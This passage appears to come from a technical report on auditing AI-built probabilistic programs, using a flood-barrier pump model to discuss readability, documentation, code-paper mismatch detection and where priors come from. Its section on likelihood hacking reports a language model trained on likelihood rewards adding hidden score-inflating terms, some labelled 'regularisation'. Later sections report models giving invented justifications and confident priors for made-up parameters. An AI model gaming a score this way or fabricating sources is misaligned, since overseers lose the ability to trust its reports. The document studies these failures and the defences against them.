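The programs that the search learned from real data were good at local rules like this. Stanek and Murali trained it on up to 300 regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. A pattern may allow something to repeat between *m* and *n* times, where *m* must not exceed *n*. With 300 examples, the learned programs broke this rule in 0.5% of cases, compared with 9.3% and 30.7% for two neural networks trained on the same examples. The programs did badly on rules that connect distant parts of a pattern. In 77% of cases, a reference back to an earlier group pointed to a group that was not yet complete. A network trained on the full collection made this mistake in only 6% of cases, so the data did contain the rule. Stanek and Murali attribute the failure to searching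 for programs that generate values from the top down. A reader could look for a variable that tracks completed groups, and its absence would explain the errors.

Stanek and Murali also trained a neural network on 10,000 samples from each learned program and then on the original examples. The network fitted the real data better than the program did in every run, even on the examples that the program could generate. A team that cared only about fit would use the network, which an audit of the program would not cover.

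### Three lines that are hard to read

Short programs with explicit distributions can still be hard to understand. Taka and colleagues give this example:

```
nu = sample(Exponential(0.1))
b = sample(Normal(100, 10))
a = sample(StudentT(df=nu, centre=0, lam=exp(-2*b)))
```

They ask how the uncertainty in `a` changes as `b` increases. Student's t-distribution resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails, and `nu` determines how heavy they are. The difficulty is `lam`, which is not a width. For large `nu` it approaches the precision, or one divided by the variance, so the width of the distribution is 1/√`lam`. Substituting the formula in the program gives

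width = 1/√(*e*^(−2*b*)) = *e*^*b*

The spread of `a` therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time `b` increases by 1. An increase of 10, one standard deviation of `b`, multiplies the spread by about 22,000. At the average value of `b`, the spread is *e*^100, or about 3 × 10^43. If `a` were a length in metres, it would typically be far greater than the diameter of the observable universe, about 10^27 metres. Yet nothing in the model's text looks alarming. The model is only an illustration, but a real one could have the same problem.

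Readers can also easily get the direction wrong. Stan's version of this distribution takes the width where this program has `lam`, so a reader used to Stan might conclude that `a` becomes more certain as `b` increases, when it actually becomes less certain. Readers may also be surprised that the first line gives `nu` an 18% chance of being 2 or less, in which case `a` has no finite variance.

The builder could avoid most of this by adding a line such as `spread_of_a = exp(b)` and using it in the distribution. A reader who doesn't want to do the algebra can run the program with a few values of `b` and compare the results.

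### Plots for people who do not read code

Taka and colleagues tested whether people understand a model better when they can experiment with it. They recruited 26 people, who didn't need to know statistics, through a university's mailing lists and social media, and randomly assigned them to two groups of 13. Everyone watched four training videos and answered 19 multiple-choice questions. Both groups saw a grid of plots, with the distribution of each variable on the diagonal and a scatter plot for each pair. One group's plots were static, while the other group could draw a box around part of a variable's range and see how the other variables' distributions changed when the plots included only the samples in the box.

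The questions covered three models whose parameters had single-letter names. In the simplest, one parameter set the average of a temperature and another its standard deviation. The second drew a number uniformly at random between *a* − *c* and *a* + *c*. The third was a regression of reaction times on the day, where some parameters set the averages and spreads of others. Each model included a parameter with no effect on the outcome. For each model, participants had to say which parameters were related to the outcome, in what way, and how the parameters were related to each other.

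In both groups, the estimated chance of a correct answer was above one half for most questions. The interactive group did clearly better on three questions about the random-number model and on one about how the regression's parameters depended on each other. One of the three random-number questions was about the parameter that had no effect on the random number. Its scatter plot had a cone shape that looked like a relationship, and people who could select slices of the plot were better at recognising that there was none. Interaction made little clear difference to accuracy on most other questions.

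The interactive group took considerably longer on simple questions, but the gap narrowed as the questions became more detailed. They were also more confident overall, and noticeably so on one question about the regression where the two groups were about equally accurate. Such extra confidence would be a drawback in an audit, because a confident reviewer may stop looking for problems.

In a group of 13, each person changes the group's score by almost 8 percentage points. If 9 of 13 people answered a question correctly in one group and 6 of 13 in the other, the difference would be 23 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to +60. With 19 questions, some large differences are also likely to appear by chance. The results are therefore little more than a reason to try interactive plots on unfamiliar models.

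Both groups worked from plots, so the study did not test whether plots are better than reading code. All the plots showed priors, without any data. Taka and colleagues left out heavy-tailed distributions because samples from them looked like a single spike, so they did not test the Student-t model they use to introduce the problem.

*Evaluating Bayesian Model Visualisations* (Stein and Williamson, 2022) gives another reason for caution. It describes a large online study that failed to reproduce earlier findings about a standard problem in Bayesian reasoning. In that study, adding diagrams to the text helped people only when the text left out the numbers.

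Stein and Williamson propose measuring comprehension by asking people for a numerical answer and comparing it with the model's. Auditors could do this with very little equipment. For example, a reader could write down the flood probability they expect before running the version of the servicing program in which both pumps share one draw of `worn`. If they write 0.0002 and the program returns 0.00052, they learn that they misunderstood a line.

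### Programs with inflated scores

Some faults are better left to a machine, which can find them reliably by examining the code without running it. Stan's compiler has an optional mode that does this. The forum post *'Pedantic Mode' is ready for your testing and feedback* shows the mode warning that a parameter "was declared but does not participate in the model". People make such mistakes by accident, but a language model rewarded for high scores may produce faults that are harder to spot.

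The usual score for a probabilistic program is the probability it gives to the observed data. This is a fair measure only if the program's probabilities for all possible data sum to one. Most languages also let the author add any number to the logarithm of this probability, through a command called `Potential` in PyMC and `target +=` in Stan. Statisticians use these commands for legitimate purposes, such as distributions that the language lacks. But a line that adds log(10,000), or about 9.21, to the original pump program has this effect:

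| What happens in one storm | Original program | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pump fails | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| Only pump A fails | 0.0099 | 99 |
| Only pump B fails | 0.0099 | 99 |
| Both pumps fail | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 10,000 |

The program's predictions stay the same, because the factor of 10,000 cancels when the software rescales the total to one, but comparisons with other programs become worthless. Without the added line, the record of 100 storms favours independent pumps over a shared supply by only 2.4 to 1, and the average flood probability is 0.0015, which is above the limit. Adding the line to the independent-pump program raises the odds to 24,000 to 1. The average flood probability then falls to about 0.0001, and the barrier appears to meet its specification.

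Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) call this likelihood hacking in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*. They define it as writing a program whose probabilities for all possible data don't sum (or, for continuous data, integrate) to one. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write PyMC programs for three yes-or-no outcomes, and used the logarithm of each program's probability for the data as the reward. A program whose probabilities sum to one can't score above zero on this task, because no probability exceeds one. Within the first few training steps, both of their training runs had produced examples of likelihood hacking, and some rewards had reached the cap of 20. One program added the same constant as in the table, about 9.21.

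Only 64 of about 17,500 valid programs in one run and 42 of about 17,000 in the other scored above zero. The instructions listed `Potential` as a permitted command.

Some of the added terms had names that sounded like standard practice, such as "regularisation", which normally means discouraging extreme parameter values. The term with that label gave a bonus of up to 138 on the logarithmic scale when a probability was close to one half. A reader who relied on the names could easily accept it. In a separate experiment on regression, a trained model wrote a Stan program that added the sum of squared errors to its score, so a worse fit scored higher. It received a reward of 1,842, when the average was about −3. A statistician would notice this within seconds, but each PyMC run produced more than 22,000 programs, too many for people to read in full.

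### A language without the loophole

Karwowski and colleagues' solution is to restrict the language. Their safe fragment has three rules:

- The program must observe each data point exactly once, and can't use it for anything else before observing it.
- The program can't add arbitrary numbers to the score.
- The program can't add two distributions together without weights, which would double the total.

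They prove that every program that follows these rules has probabilities that sum to one. For example, suppose a program observes pump A's result and then pump B's, perhaps using A's result to set B's probability. Whatever A's result, the probabilities of B's two results sum to one. Summing the joint probabilities over B's results therefore leaves the probability of A's result, and summing that over A's results gives one. The proof applies the same reasoning to any number of data points.

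SafeStan is a prototype that checks Stan programs against similar rules. Of 1,163 published Stan models, 62% passed unchanged or after small mechanical edits. Karwowski and colleagues estimate that 79.5% would pass if modelers replaced improper priors, whose probabilities don't sum to one, and if Stan had a built-in command for mixtures. Stan users usually write mixtures with `target +=`, which SafeStan forbids. A mixture like the one AutoStan used for outliers would therefore fail the check if written this way, even though its probabilities sum to one.

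The proof is stronger evidence than the experiments. A related checker for PyMC rejected all 20 hacking programs the researchers selected and accepted the one honest program they tried. They also used a light version of SafeStan during a training run of 4,800 programs. It penalised eight, five of which only mentioned `Potential` in a comment. All 218 programs sampled from the run had probabilities that summed to one, whereas 11 of 961 from runs without a checker did not. At that failure rate, a sample of 218 would contain no failures about 8% of the time, so it is too small to show that SafeStan reduced hacking. But the proof concerns an idealised language and doesn't cover numerical errors such as overflow.

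### Valid programs with false assumptions

Both barrier programs, with and without the shared power supply, follow the three rules. Their probabilities sum to one, every variable has a purpose, and a unit checker would find no errors. They would still follow the rules if someone changed the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.5. A static check can establish that a program defines a proper probability model, but not that the model describes the barrier correctly.

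Honest scoring narrows the choice somewhat. Karwowski and colleagues show that, once likelihood hacking is impossible, the program whose distribution is closest to the true data distribution has the highest expected score. But the model with the servicing column matched the log closely and was still unsafe to use, and a log of single pump runs could not reveal the shared power supply.

An attentive auditor who reads the program might ask about the power supply. But they can't tell from the code whether the builder checked the wiring, assumed that the supplies were separate, or never thought about power, because the code is the same in all three cases.

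## Which modelling decisions need to be written down?

A builder should write down and explain every choice that the data did not determine and that could change what people conclude from the model. An auditor mainly needs to know what the model leaves out, which distributions it uses, what it treats as independent, which data the builder discarded, how the software approximates the posterior, and under what conditions people may use the model. A reader can find some of these choices in the program, but not the reasons for them.

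### Six kinds of decision

| Decision | Example from the flood barrier | What a reader can learn from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and omitted variables | The model has no power supply | Which variables it includes |
| Distributions | Every storm has the same failure probability | The distribution, but not whether anyone considered another |
| Independence | A failure of pump A says nothing about pump B | That no line connects the pumps |
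| Data exclusions | The builder removed 20 pump runs from the log | Often nothing, if the removal came before the program ran |
| Approximations in inference | The software uses the average failure rate instead of the whole posterior | The method, but not the size of the error |
| Range of conditions | In every storm in the log, the water stayed below two metres | Usually nothing |

The record should start with the model's purpose, because whether an omission matters depends on what the model is for. *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm, 2020), which accompanies a standard for describing simulation models, recommends a purpose specific enough to decide what belongs in the model. Predicting a community's "vulnerability to flooding" is too vague, because it could mean drowning, travel delays or property damage. The pump program has a similar problem. It counts a flood only when both pumps fail,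 but a single failure could also put water in the streets if the remaining pump can't keep up with a severe storm.

Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025) point out in *Statistical Workflow* that a builder who uses a distribution because it is the usual one has still made an assumption. They add that analysts often neglect the choice of what to measure. If a maintenance log records only whether a pump's motor started, a pump that starts with a blocked inlet counts as a success.

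Data exclusions can decide whether the barrier meets its specification. Suppose the full log had 220 runs with nine failures, and the builder dropped 20 runs with six failures as unusual. That leaves the log of 200 runs and three failures, which gives a flood probability of about 0.00022. The full log would give the posterior `Beta(10, 310)` and a flood probability of 10/320 × 11/321, or about 0.0011, which is above the limit of 0.001. Dropping the runs was reasonable if the failures came from a switch that engineers have since replaced, but a serious mistake if they came from the worst storms.

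The approximation in the table matters less, because it makes the flood probability only about 20% too low.

Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Workflow*, give a good example of why the range of conditions matters. They modelled the putts of professional golfers with some simple geometry. A ball of radius *r* drops into a hole of radius *R* at distance *x* if its direction is off by less than sin⁻¹((*R* − *r*)/*x*). If the golfers' errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the probability of success is

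2Φ(sin⁻¹((*R* − *r*)/*x*) / *σ*) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They estimated *σ*, the only unknown, at 1.53 degrees, and the model fitted much better than a standard regression with two unknowns. Several years later they received data on putts of up to 75 feet. Beyond 20 feet, golfers succeeded less often than the model predicted, and the next version took account of how hard they hit the ball. A note that the first model ignored this would have warned anyone who wanted to use it for long putts.

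Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to represent the domain in which each part applies, and want people to be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts while the AI system runs. For the barrier, the builder could write the range as a condition that software checks during each storm. If the water rises above two metres, the guarantee no longer applies and the crew takes over.

### Standards for human modellers

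Statisticians and simulation modellers already have standards for documenting models. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) lists what a report of a Bayesian analysis should contain. The ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol covers agent-based models, which simulate individuals such as animals or households. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) presents its current version and briefly describes TRACE, a broader format that includes ODD. Bayesian workflow is advice on how to build models. In *Bayesian Workflow book*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2026) describe their longer treatment of it as "not a checklist or cookbook".

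| Standard | What it asks of the modeller |
|---|---|
| Kruschke's guidelines | Explain the variables and the likelihood, and justify the prior. Report the software and evidence that its sampling settled down. Describe the posterior and compare simulated data with real data. Give the criteria for any decision. Show what happens under other priors. Publish code and data that run on another computer. |
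| ODD | Describe the purpose, the kinds of individual and their variables, the order of events, 11 design concepts such as interaction and randomness, the starting state, the input data, and every submodel in enough detail for someone else to program it. |
| TRACE | Document the whole development of the model, including how the modellers set its parameters, analysed it and evaluated it. |
| Bayesian workflow | Build and compare a series of models, check them against simulated and real data, and use version control to keep notes on findings and decisions. |

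ODD mainly serves readers who want to rebuild a model, which they can do without knowing the reasons for its design. Its guidance describes those reasons as "not required by ODD but strongly recommended", partly because writing them down makes modellers think about alternatives. An auditor has to judge the reasons, so an audit requires them to be written down.

Kruschke does ask analysts to justify the prior and to state how far beyond the data a forecast should reach. He also asks those who use approximations other than the standard sampling methods to report how inaccurate the approximations are, especially at the ends of an interval, where rare failures lie. But his guidelines assume that researchers report all the relevant data and analyses honestly, so they are not designed to catch a builder who drops 20 pump runs without reporting it.

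The standards differ on code comments. Kruschke wants thorough explanatory comments, whereas Gelman and colleagues want few, because comments "quickly go stale" as the code changes. Instead of naming a variable `x17` and adding a comment that it is an oxygen level and should be positive, they would name it `oxygen_level` and have the software enforce a lower limit of zero. This can replace a comment that explains what a line does, but no variable name can explain why the builder treated the pumps as independent. That reason needs an entry in a separate record. The entry should point to the line of code, and someone should review the entry whenever the line is edited.

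Even a page-long program contains dozens of decisions, and not all of them need a full entry. Gelman and colleagues suggest choosing with a multiverse analysis, in which the modeller runs every version of the model that passes the checks and sees which conclusions change. Replacing the prior `Beta(1, 99)` with `Beta(2, 198)`, which has the same average but counts for twice as much evidence, changes the flood probability from 0.00022 to 0.00019. Adding the shared power supply to the original program changes that probability from 0.0001 to 0.005, so the independence assumption needs the more careful entry.

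### How well authors document their models

Authors often leave out basic information. Kruschke cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian analyses, in which 56% did not give the numbers that define the prior and 88% did not test how much the prior mattered. In a review of 70 epidemiology articles, 33 did not specify the prior and 66 reported no sensitivity analysis. Of 17 articles about medical devices, only six explained the model. These reviews all predate Kruschke's guidelines, so they don't show whether the guidelines help. They do suggest that authors need a checklist, especially since Kruschke notes that many researchers wrongly believe they already report everything important.

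ODD has existed since 2006, and its record is mixed. Grimm and colleagues found that the share of papers on agent-based models that cite it had grown significantly only in the life sciences, and had changed little overall since 2011. Many papers that cite ODD don't follow it fully, and some of their descriptions lack the detail needed to rebuild the model. Grimm and colleagues think the main reason is that modellers describe the model they have in mind, and their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." Full descriptions are also long, often five to ten pages, so they end up in supplements that reviewers may read less carefully, if at all.

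### An entry for independent pumps

The following entry covers the claim that the pumps fail independently. The facts about the building are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In any storm, a failure of one pump does not change the probability that the other fails. |
| Line of code | `pump_b_fails = sample(Bernoulli(0.01))`, which does not refer to pump A. |
| Alternatives considered | The wiring diagram rules out a shared power supply. Both pumps date from the same year, but the model ignores shared wear. Nobody has investigated whether debris could block both inlets. |
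| Evidence | A wiring diagram from 2019 shows two supplies. In 100 storms, one pump failed on two occasions and both never failed together. This favours independence over a shared supply by only 2.4 to 1. |
| Consequence if false | If a shared cause stops both pumps in one storm out of 200, the flood probability is 0.005, five times the limit. |
| Check that would expose it | On a dry day, switch off each supply in turn and see which pumps stop. Inspect both inlets after every storm. Repeat the first check after any change to the wiring. |

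The admission that nobody has investigated debris is the most useful part for an auditor, who could not have learned this from the code or the log.

The builder could improve the entry by calculating how far the claim can be from the truth before the guarantee fails. Let *c* be the probability that a shared cause stops both pumps in a storm, and keep each pump's total failure probability at 0.01. If no shared cause occurs, each pump then fails with probability (0.01 − *c*)/(1 − *c*), and the probability of a flood is

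*c* + (0.01 − *c*)² / (1 − *c*)

This reaches the limit of 0.001 when *c* is about 0.00092, or one storm in 1,090. At ten storms a year, the guarantee fails if shared causes of all kinds stop both pumps more than about once in 109 years. Someone who knows the river but knows nothing about probabilistic programs can judge whether debris is likely to block both inlets that often.

Other systems need similar entries. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. An entry for the claim that the three sensors fail independently would have to cover heavy rain, mud on the car and a shared power cable.

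### Documents that do not match the code

An AI builder could fill in such an entry for every line of a program within minutes. This would remove the tedium that makes people skip documentation, but the entries would read equally well whether or not they were true.

Written descriptions of a model may also leave out the parts that matter most. *ODD+LLM* (2026) discusses YuLan-OneSim, which generates social simulations from ODD descriptions written by a language model. Language models also play the people in these simulations. The descriptions cover the types of people and how they interact, but not how the program assembles the information each person receives or turns a reply into an action. Without those details, a reader can't tell how the simulated people come to behave as they do.

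Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, tested whether language models can find mismatches between research papers, mostly about AI, and their code. They collected 92 real discrepancies, across 72 papers, from complaints on the software site GitHub and published attempts to reproduce results. They left out ordinary bugs and trivial details. In one case, the paper describes scaling and shifting the values in a neural network by learned amounts, but the code first squeezes both amounts into the range from 0 to 1.

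Each model received a paper and its code and had to list the discrepancies between them. The best two of the 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). Most of what the models reported was correct. In a closer study of 20 papers, 95% of the discrepancies that Gemini 2.5 Pro reported were real, but it found only 41% of the known ones. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider misses worse than false alarms, because a person can discard a false alarm, while a miss leads them to believe that the code matches the paper when it doesn't.

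The models were best at detecting steps that the paper described but the code lacked, and worst at detecting steps in the code that the paper did not mention. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that this is because a reviewer can look for each of the paper's claims in the code, but has no claim to look for when the paper omits a step, and programs contain many lines that no paper needs to mention. So a reviewer of the barrier model would probably notice if the documents described pump wear and the program had no `worn` variable, but could more easily miss a line of code that drops 20 runs from the log.

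Newer systems do much better. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the same 92 discrepancies. A single copy of the model found 58.7%. They then divided the work among several copies. Some checked whether the code did what the paper claimed, and others checked whether the paper described what the code did. This raised the share found to 75%, but about a quarter of the reports were now false alarms. After Liu and colleagues added a step to clarify vague claims and filters to remove trivial ones, the system found 80.4%, and 94% of its reports were correct. On average across four language models, the gain was largest for steps that the paper did not mention.

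The system also found 45 valid mismatches across 20 recent papers from leading AI conferences, so mismatches are common even in peer-reviewed work. But both studies took their 92 test cases from mismatches that people had already noticed and reported, so the systems might do worse on those that people overlook.

Auditors could start from the code and require a written entry for every distribution, every fixed number and every line that removes data. A simple script could list the lines without an entry, and a reviewer would then compare each entry with the line it describes.

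### Translation into English and back

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a test that could make a model's description match its code from the start. To keep machine-learned theories of the world open to human inspection, they suggest favouring those that survive translation into natural language and back with little error. For a program, the test might work like this:

1. A language model describes the program in English.
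2. A second language model, which has not seen the program, writes a new program from the description.
3. Software compares the probabilities that the two programs give to the same outcomes.

Suppose the original program includes the shared power supply, and the description reads, "Each pump fails in one storm in a hundred, and a flood follows if both fail." The second model would probably write a program in which the pumps fail independently. That program would make floods far too rare, and the comparison would show that the description had left something out.

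The result depends on how the software measures the error. The two programs differ most in the probability that exactly one pump fails, where the gap is 0.00985. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the software would therefore accept the translation, even though floods are 50 times as likely in one program as in the other. It would be better to compare the two programs by the ratio of their values for the quantity in the safety specification. The comparison should also cover every action open to the AI system, because the original pump program and the one with `service_worn` as an input differ only when the crew stops servicing worn pumps.

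A perfect round trip would still preserve any error that the description states accurately. "The pumps fail independently, each with probability 0.01" translates into the original program and back without loss, even if the building's wiring can make the pumps fail together. The round trip would also preserve a wrong prior, a poor definition of a flood, and the effects of removing 20 runs from the log before the program read it.

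False reasons would also go undetected. For example, the description might add that the pumps are independent because they have separate power supplies. The second model would write the same program whether or not this was true, because the reason doesn't affect any line of code. Yet an auditor might well find that sentence the most persuasive in the description.

A successful round trip also doesn't show that people can understand the description. "Draw *x* from a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99" translates perfectly but means little to most pump engineers. If the same language model translates in both directions, it may also fill gaps in the description with its own default assumptions. It might turn "pumps of ordinary reliability" into a failure probability of 0.01 every time, while an engineer would take the same words to mean 0.03. A more informative test would be to give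 an engineer the description, ask how likely a flood is in several situations, and compare the answers with the program's.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a similar limit in a different consistency check. Software compared the numbers in research reports with the results files and run logs behind them. It flagged all 49 reports in which these disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three places. A language model that reviewed those 25 flagged 23 and correctly identified the fault in 21. A reviewer can thus catch some errors that a consistency check misses, but to catch a missing power supply, it would need information about the building that is in neither the program nor its description.

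## Where did the priors come from?

A prior can come from earlier data, published studies, expert interviews, a software default or a language model's suggestion. When data are scarce, the prior alone can determine whether a system is judged to meet its safety specification, so an auditor needs to know where the prior came from.

### Ten thousand storms that nobody observed

Let *c* be the probability that a shared power failure stops both pumps in a storm. Engineers have recorded 100 storms without such a failure. Here is what two priors make of this record:

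| Prior for *c* | Average before the data | Posterior | Average after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Beta(1, 1)` | 0.5 | `Beta(1, 101)` | 1/102, or about 0.0098 |
| `Beta(1, 9999)` | 0.0001 | `Beta(1, 10099)` | 1/10,100, or about 0.0001 |

Every shared failure causes a flood, so with `Beta(1, 1)` the flood probability is at least 0.0098, almost ten times the limit of 0.001. With `Beta(1, 9999)` the probability is about 0.0002, including storms in which the pumps break down separately, so the barrier meets its specification.

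*Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) measures the weight of a beta prior by adding its two parameters, which gives roughly the number of observations the prior is worth. `Beta(1, 9999)` therefore has the weight of 10,000 storms, or a thousand years of records at ten storms a year. Nobody at this barrier collected those records. A prior of the form `Beta(1, b)` meets the limit only if *b* is at least about 990, so the prior has to contribute roughly ten times as much evidence as the log.

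### Earlier data and published studies

Earlier data are the easiest source to check. Suppose similar barriers elsewhere went through 9,998 storms without a shared failure. Adding these storms to `Beta(1, 1)` gives exactly `Beta(1, 9999)`. An auditor can request the records and check whether those barriers have the same kind of wiring. If they are only partly comparable, a statistician can count each of their storms as a fraction of a storm here. At one twentieth, the posterior average is 1/602, or about 0.0017, and the barrier does not pass. It passes only if each storm elsewhere counts as at least a tenth of a storm here. An electrician with both wiring diagrams could judge whether that is reasonable.

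Priors can also come from published studies, which take longer to collect. *Distribird* (Süli, Eigner and Hollós, 2026) describes a tool in which language models search for papers, read them in full, extract the reported values and judge how well each study matches the user's problem. Ordinary software then fits a distribution. If the tool finds five or more values, it picks the best-fitting of several types of distribution. If it finds two to four, it widens the estimated spread by 50%. If it finds none, it returns a very wide prior and labels it uninformative. For the incubation period of COVID-19, it used 85 values from 43 papers and dropped 12 less relevant ones. A reviewer can trace each value back to a sentence in a paper.

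This still leaves room for judgement. For aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much light particles in the air block, the tool centred its prior on 0.51 when it ran on one language model, which extracted 310 values, and on 0.31 when it ran on another, which extracted 654. An auditor should therefore check some of the values the tool left out, as well as some it used.

The tool uses about a million tokens (pieces of text that a language model reads or writes) and takes 20 to 40 minutes for each parameter. On 24 parameters from ten fields, its priors were about as accurate as those from asking a language model a single question. Süli and colleagues recommend the tool because people can check its sources.

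### Experts and software defaults

When there are no records, analysts can ask experts. According to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of the field, most people can't express what they know as probabilities, but will give numbers if asked, perhaps after very superficial thinking. Structured methods are meant to prevent this, and Selby and colleagues describe three. In SHELF, a facilitator leads a group discussion, and the experts may build a histogram by placing chips in bins. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates over several rounds, with anonymous feedback between them. In Cooke's method, analysts give more weight to experts whose estimates are accurate and precise. They can test this by asking the experts seed questions to which the analysts already know the answers.

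An auditor should look at who the experts were and how they performed on the seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes an elicitation session for a clinical trial in motor neurone disease. Three experts, with 8 to 25 years of research experience, answered ten seed questions and questions about five parameters. Two had helped write the trial's funding application. That is a reason to compare their estimates with those of people who had no stake in the trial, though it doesn't make the estimates wrong.

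The auditor also needs the experts' original answers, because an analyst has to turn them into a distribution. *elicito* (2025), which presents software for this step, notes that several priors can fit the same answers equally well. Suppose an engineer says only that shared failures happen in one storm in 10,000 on average. Both `Beta(1, 9999)` and `Beta(0.1, 999.9)` have that average, so the analyst has to choose between them. After 100 storms without a shared failure, both still give a probability of about 0.0001. If one of the 100 storms had brought a shared failure, the first prior would give 0.0002 and the second 0.001.

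Sometimes nobody chooses the prior. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) points out that popular modelling packages supply default priors, which should work well when the data are informative enough to outweigh them. The data on shared failures are not informative enough. `Beta(1, 1)`, a common default for an unknown probability, treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Despite looking neutral, it gives a 99% probability to values of *c* above 0.01, which are impossible if each pump fails in only 1% of storms. A uniform prior from 0 to 0.01 would be more sensible. It gives a posterior average of about 0.0042, so the barrier still fails.

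### Priors from language models

Language models can suggest a prior within seconds, and several groups have tested how good these suggestions are. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) asked for priors on the coefficients of linear models, which state how strongly each input affects a prediction. It worded each question 100 ways and combined the answers. On one artificial and five medical datasets, the best of these priors led to better predictions than a standard normal prior, which is centred on zero. On a private dataset of urinary tract infections in people with dementia, the linear model reached its peak accuracy with about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than with the standard normal prior.

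Other ways of setting a prior are harder to beat. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared language models' priors with methods that centre the coefficients on zero and let the data determine how far they may move. It used 20 data points from each of 18 public datasets chosen by rules written in advance. The language model's prior clearly improved predictions on six datasets, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made predictions more than 5% worse on four datasets, with a maximum of 57%, and made little difference on the other eight.

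Zou and Liu also hid the names of the inputs. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned a standard normal prior every time, so its useful information had come from the names. In another test, they asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to suggest coefficients for three problems with known formulas, such as the pressure drop in a pipe, without showing it the formulas. It got the direction of every effect right and correctly gave irrelevant inputs an average effect of zero, but it often got the sizes wrong. This would be a serious weakness for the barrier. Everyone agrees that shared power failures are possible and rare, but the guarantee depends on whether *c* is 0.0001 or 0.002.

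The models are also overconfident. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. Each answer came with a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but more reasoning did not consistently help, and web search made the estimates worse overall in a small experiment. The most effective remedy was to widen each model's ranges by an amount calculated from questions with known answers, which brought most models close to 95%.

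In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models to estimate 178 statistics and found that the models' priors carried about as much weight as five observations. `Beta(1, 4)` has the weight of five storms and would give the barrier a posterior average of 1/105, or about 0.0095. A language model can just as easily write `Beta(1, 9999)`, which has the weight of 10,000 storms. When Selby and colleagues asked for priors on proportions, one small model sometimes gave a first parameter of 1,000 or more.

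Auditors should also read the results behind a favourable summary. In *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025) used language models to set priors for side effects in a cancer trial, and report that all of these priors beat a published one. In their results, only five of 12 settings beat it, one tied and six did worse. The differences were smaller than the variation between test runs.

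AI companies have since released stronger models than those in these experiments, and current models may well give better priors. A builder can test this by asking its model about similar quantities with known values, such as failure rates at other barriers.

### Sources that nobody consulted

A language model can usually explain where its number came from, but the explanation may be invented. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) asked three models for priors on risk factors for heart disease and told them to justify each number by "simulating the consultation of relevant literature". All three gave convincing justifications that cited two real and respected studies, the Framingham Heart Study and the MONICA project. But a simulated consultation doesn't show that the numbers came from those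 studies, because a language model can write a plausible justification for any number, however it produced that number.

A model can even produce a confident prior for a quantity that doesn't exist. Süli and colleagues prompted six models for priors on five parameters that nobody could have measured. Some were internal settings of other software, and others had made-up names such as `mumblesnort_factor`. In 11 of the 30 cases the model returned a confident prior, and it never warned that the parameter might not be real. Distribird, which checks for such requests in a separate step, flagged them every time. It also marked 29% of its results for real parameters as suspicious, mostly where it had found few published values.

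When a prior cites a study, an auditor can open the study and look for the number. If the number isn't there, the prior is the model's own suggestion and should carry very little weight. Arai and colleagues made this check impossible because their prompt told the model to draw on published trials but accepted only two numbers in reply, with no citations.

### Counting the same data twice

Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the prior doesn't already include the data. Suppose the barrier's operator publishes a report on its 100 storms, and a language model is trained on the report. The model then suggests `Beta(1, 101)` as a prior, which correctly summarizes those storms. If the program conditions on the same storms again, the posterior mean falls to 1/202, or about 0.005, which is about half the correct value, even though no new storm has occurred.

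Asking the model several times can have the same effect. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors in repeated answers, answers to reworded questions and answers from different companies' models. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one answer. A builder who treated ten answers of `Beta(1, 101)` as independent evidence would combine them into `Beta(1, 1001)`. With the log added, the posterior average would be about 0.0009, and the barrier would just meet its limit only because the question had been repeated.

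Researchers have tried to detect when a model has memorised a dataset. Selby and colleagues showed three models a single row from each of 11 datasets, without column headings, and GPT-3.5 identified six of the datasets. Zou and Liu ruled out memorisation by collecting New York house sales from May and June 2026, which the model could not have been trained on. Its prior still reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional method. The prior must therefore have contained general information about house prices, as a prior should.

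A private pump log is unlikely to be in any model's training data. The greater risk is that an AI builder reads the log and then chooses a prior to fit it. An auditor therefore needs to know when the builder set the prior and what it had seen by then.

### A usable provenance record

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general scheme called PROV for recording where things came from. It has three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset, a prompt or a prior. An activity uses or produces entities, as a literature search does. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with responsibility for an activity. Here is a record for `Beta(1, 9999)`, with invented facts:

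| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entity: prior | `Beta(1, 9999)` for *c*, the probability of a shared power failure per storm. |
| Entity: source | A national register of barrier failures, 2025 edition, with a link to the exact file. |
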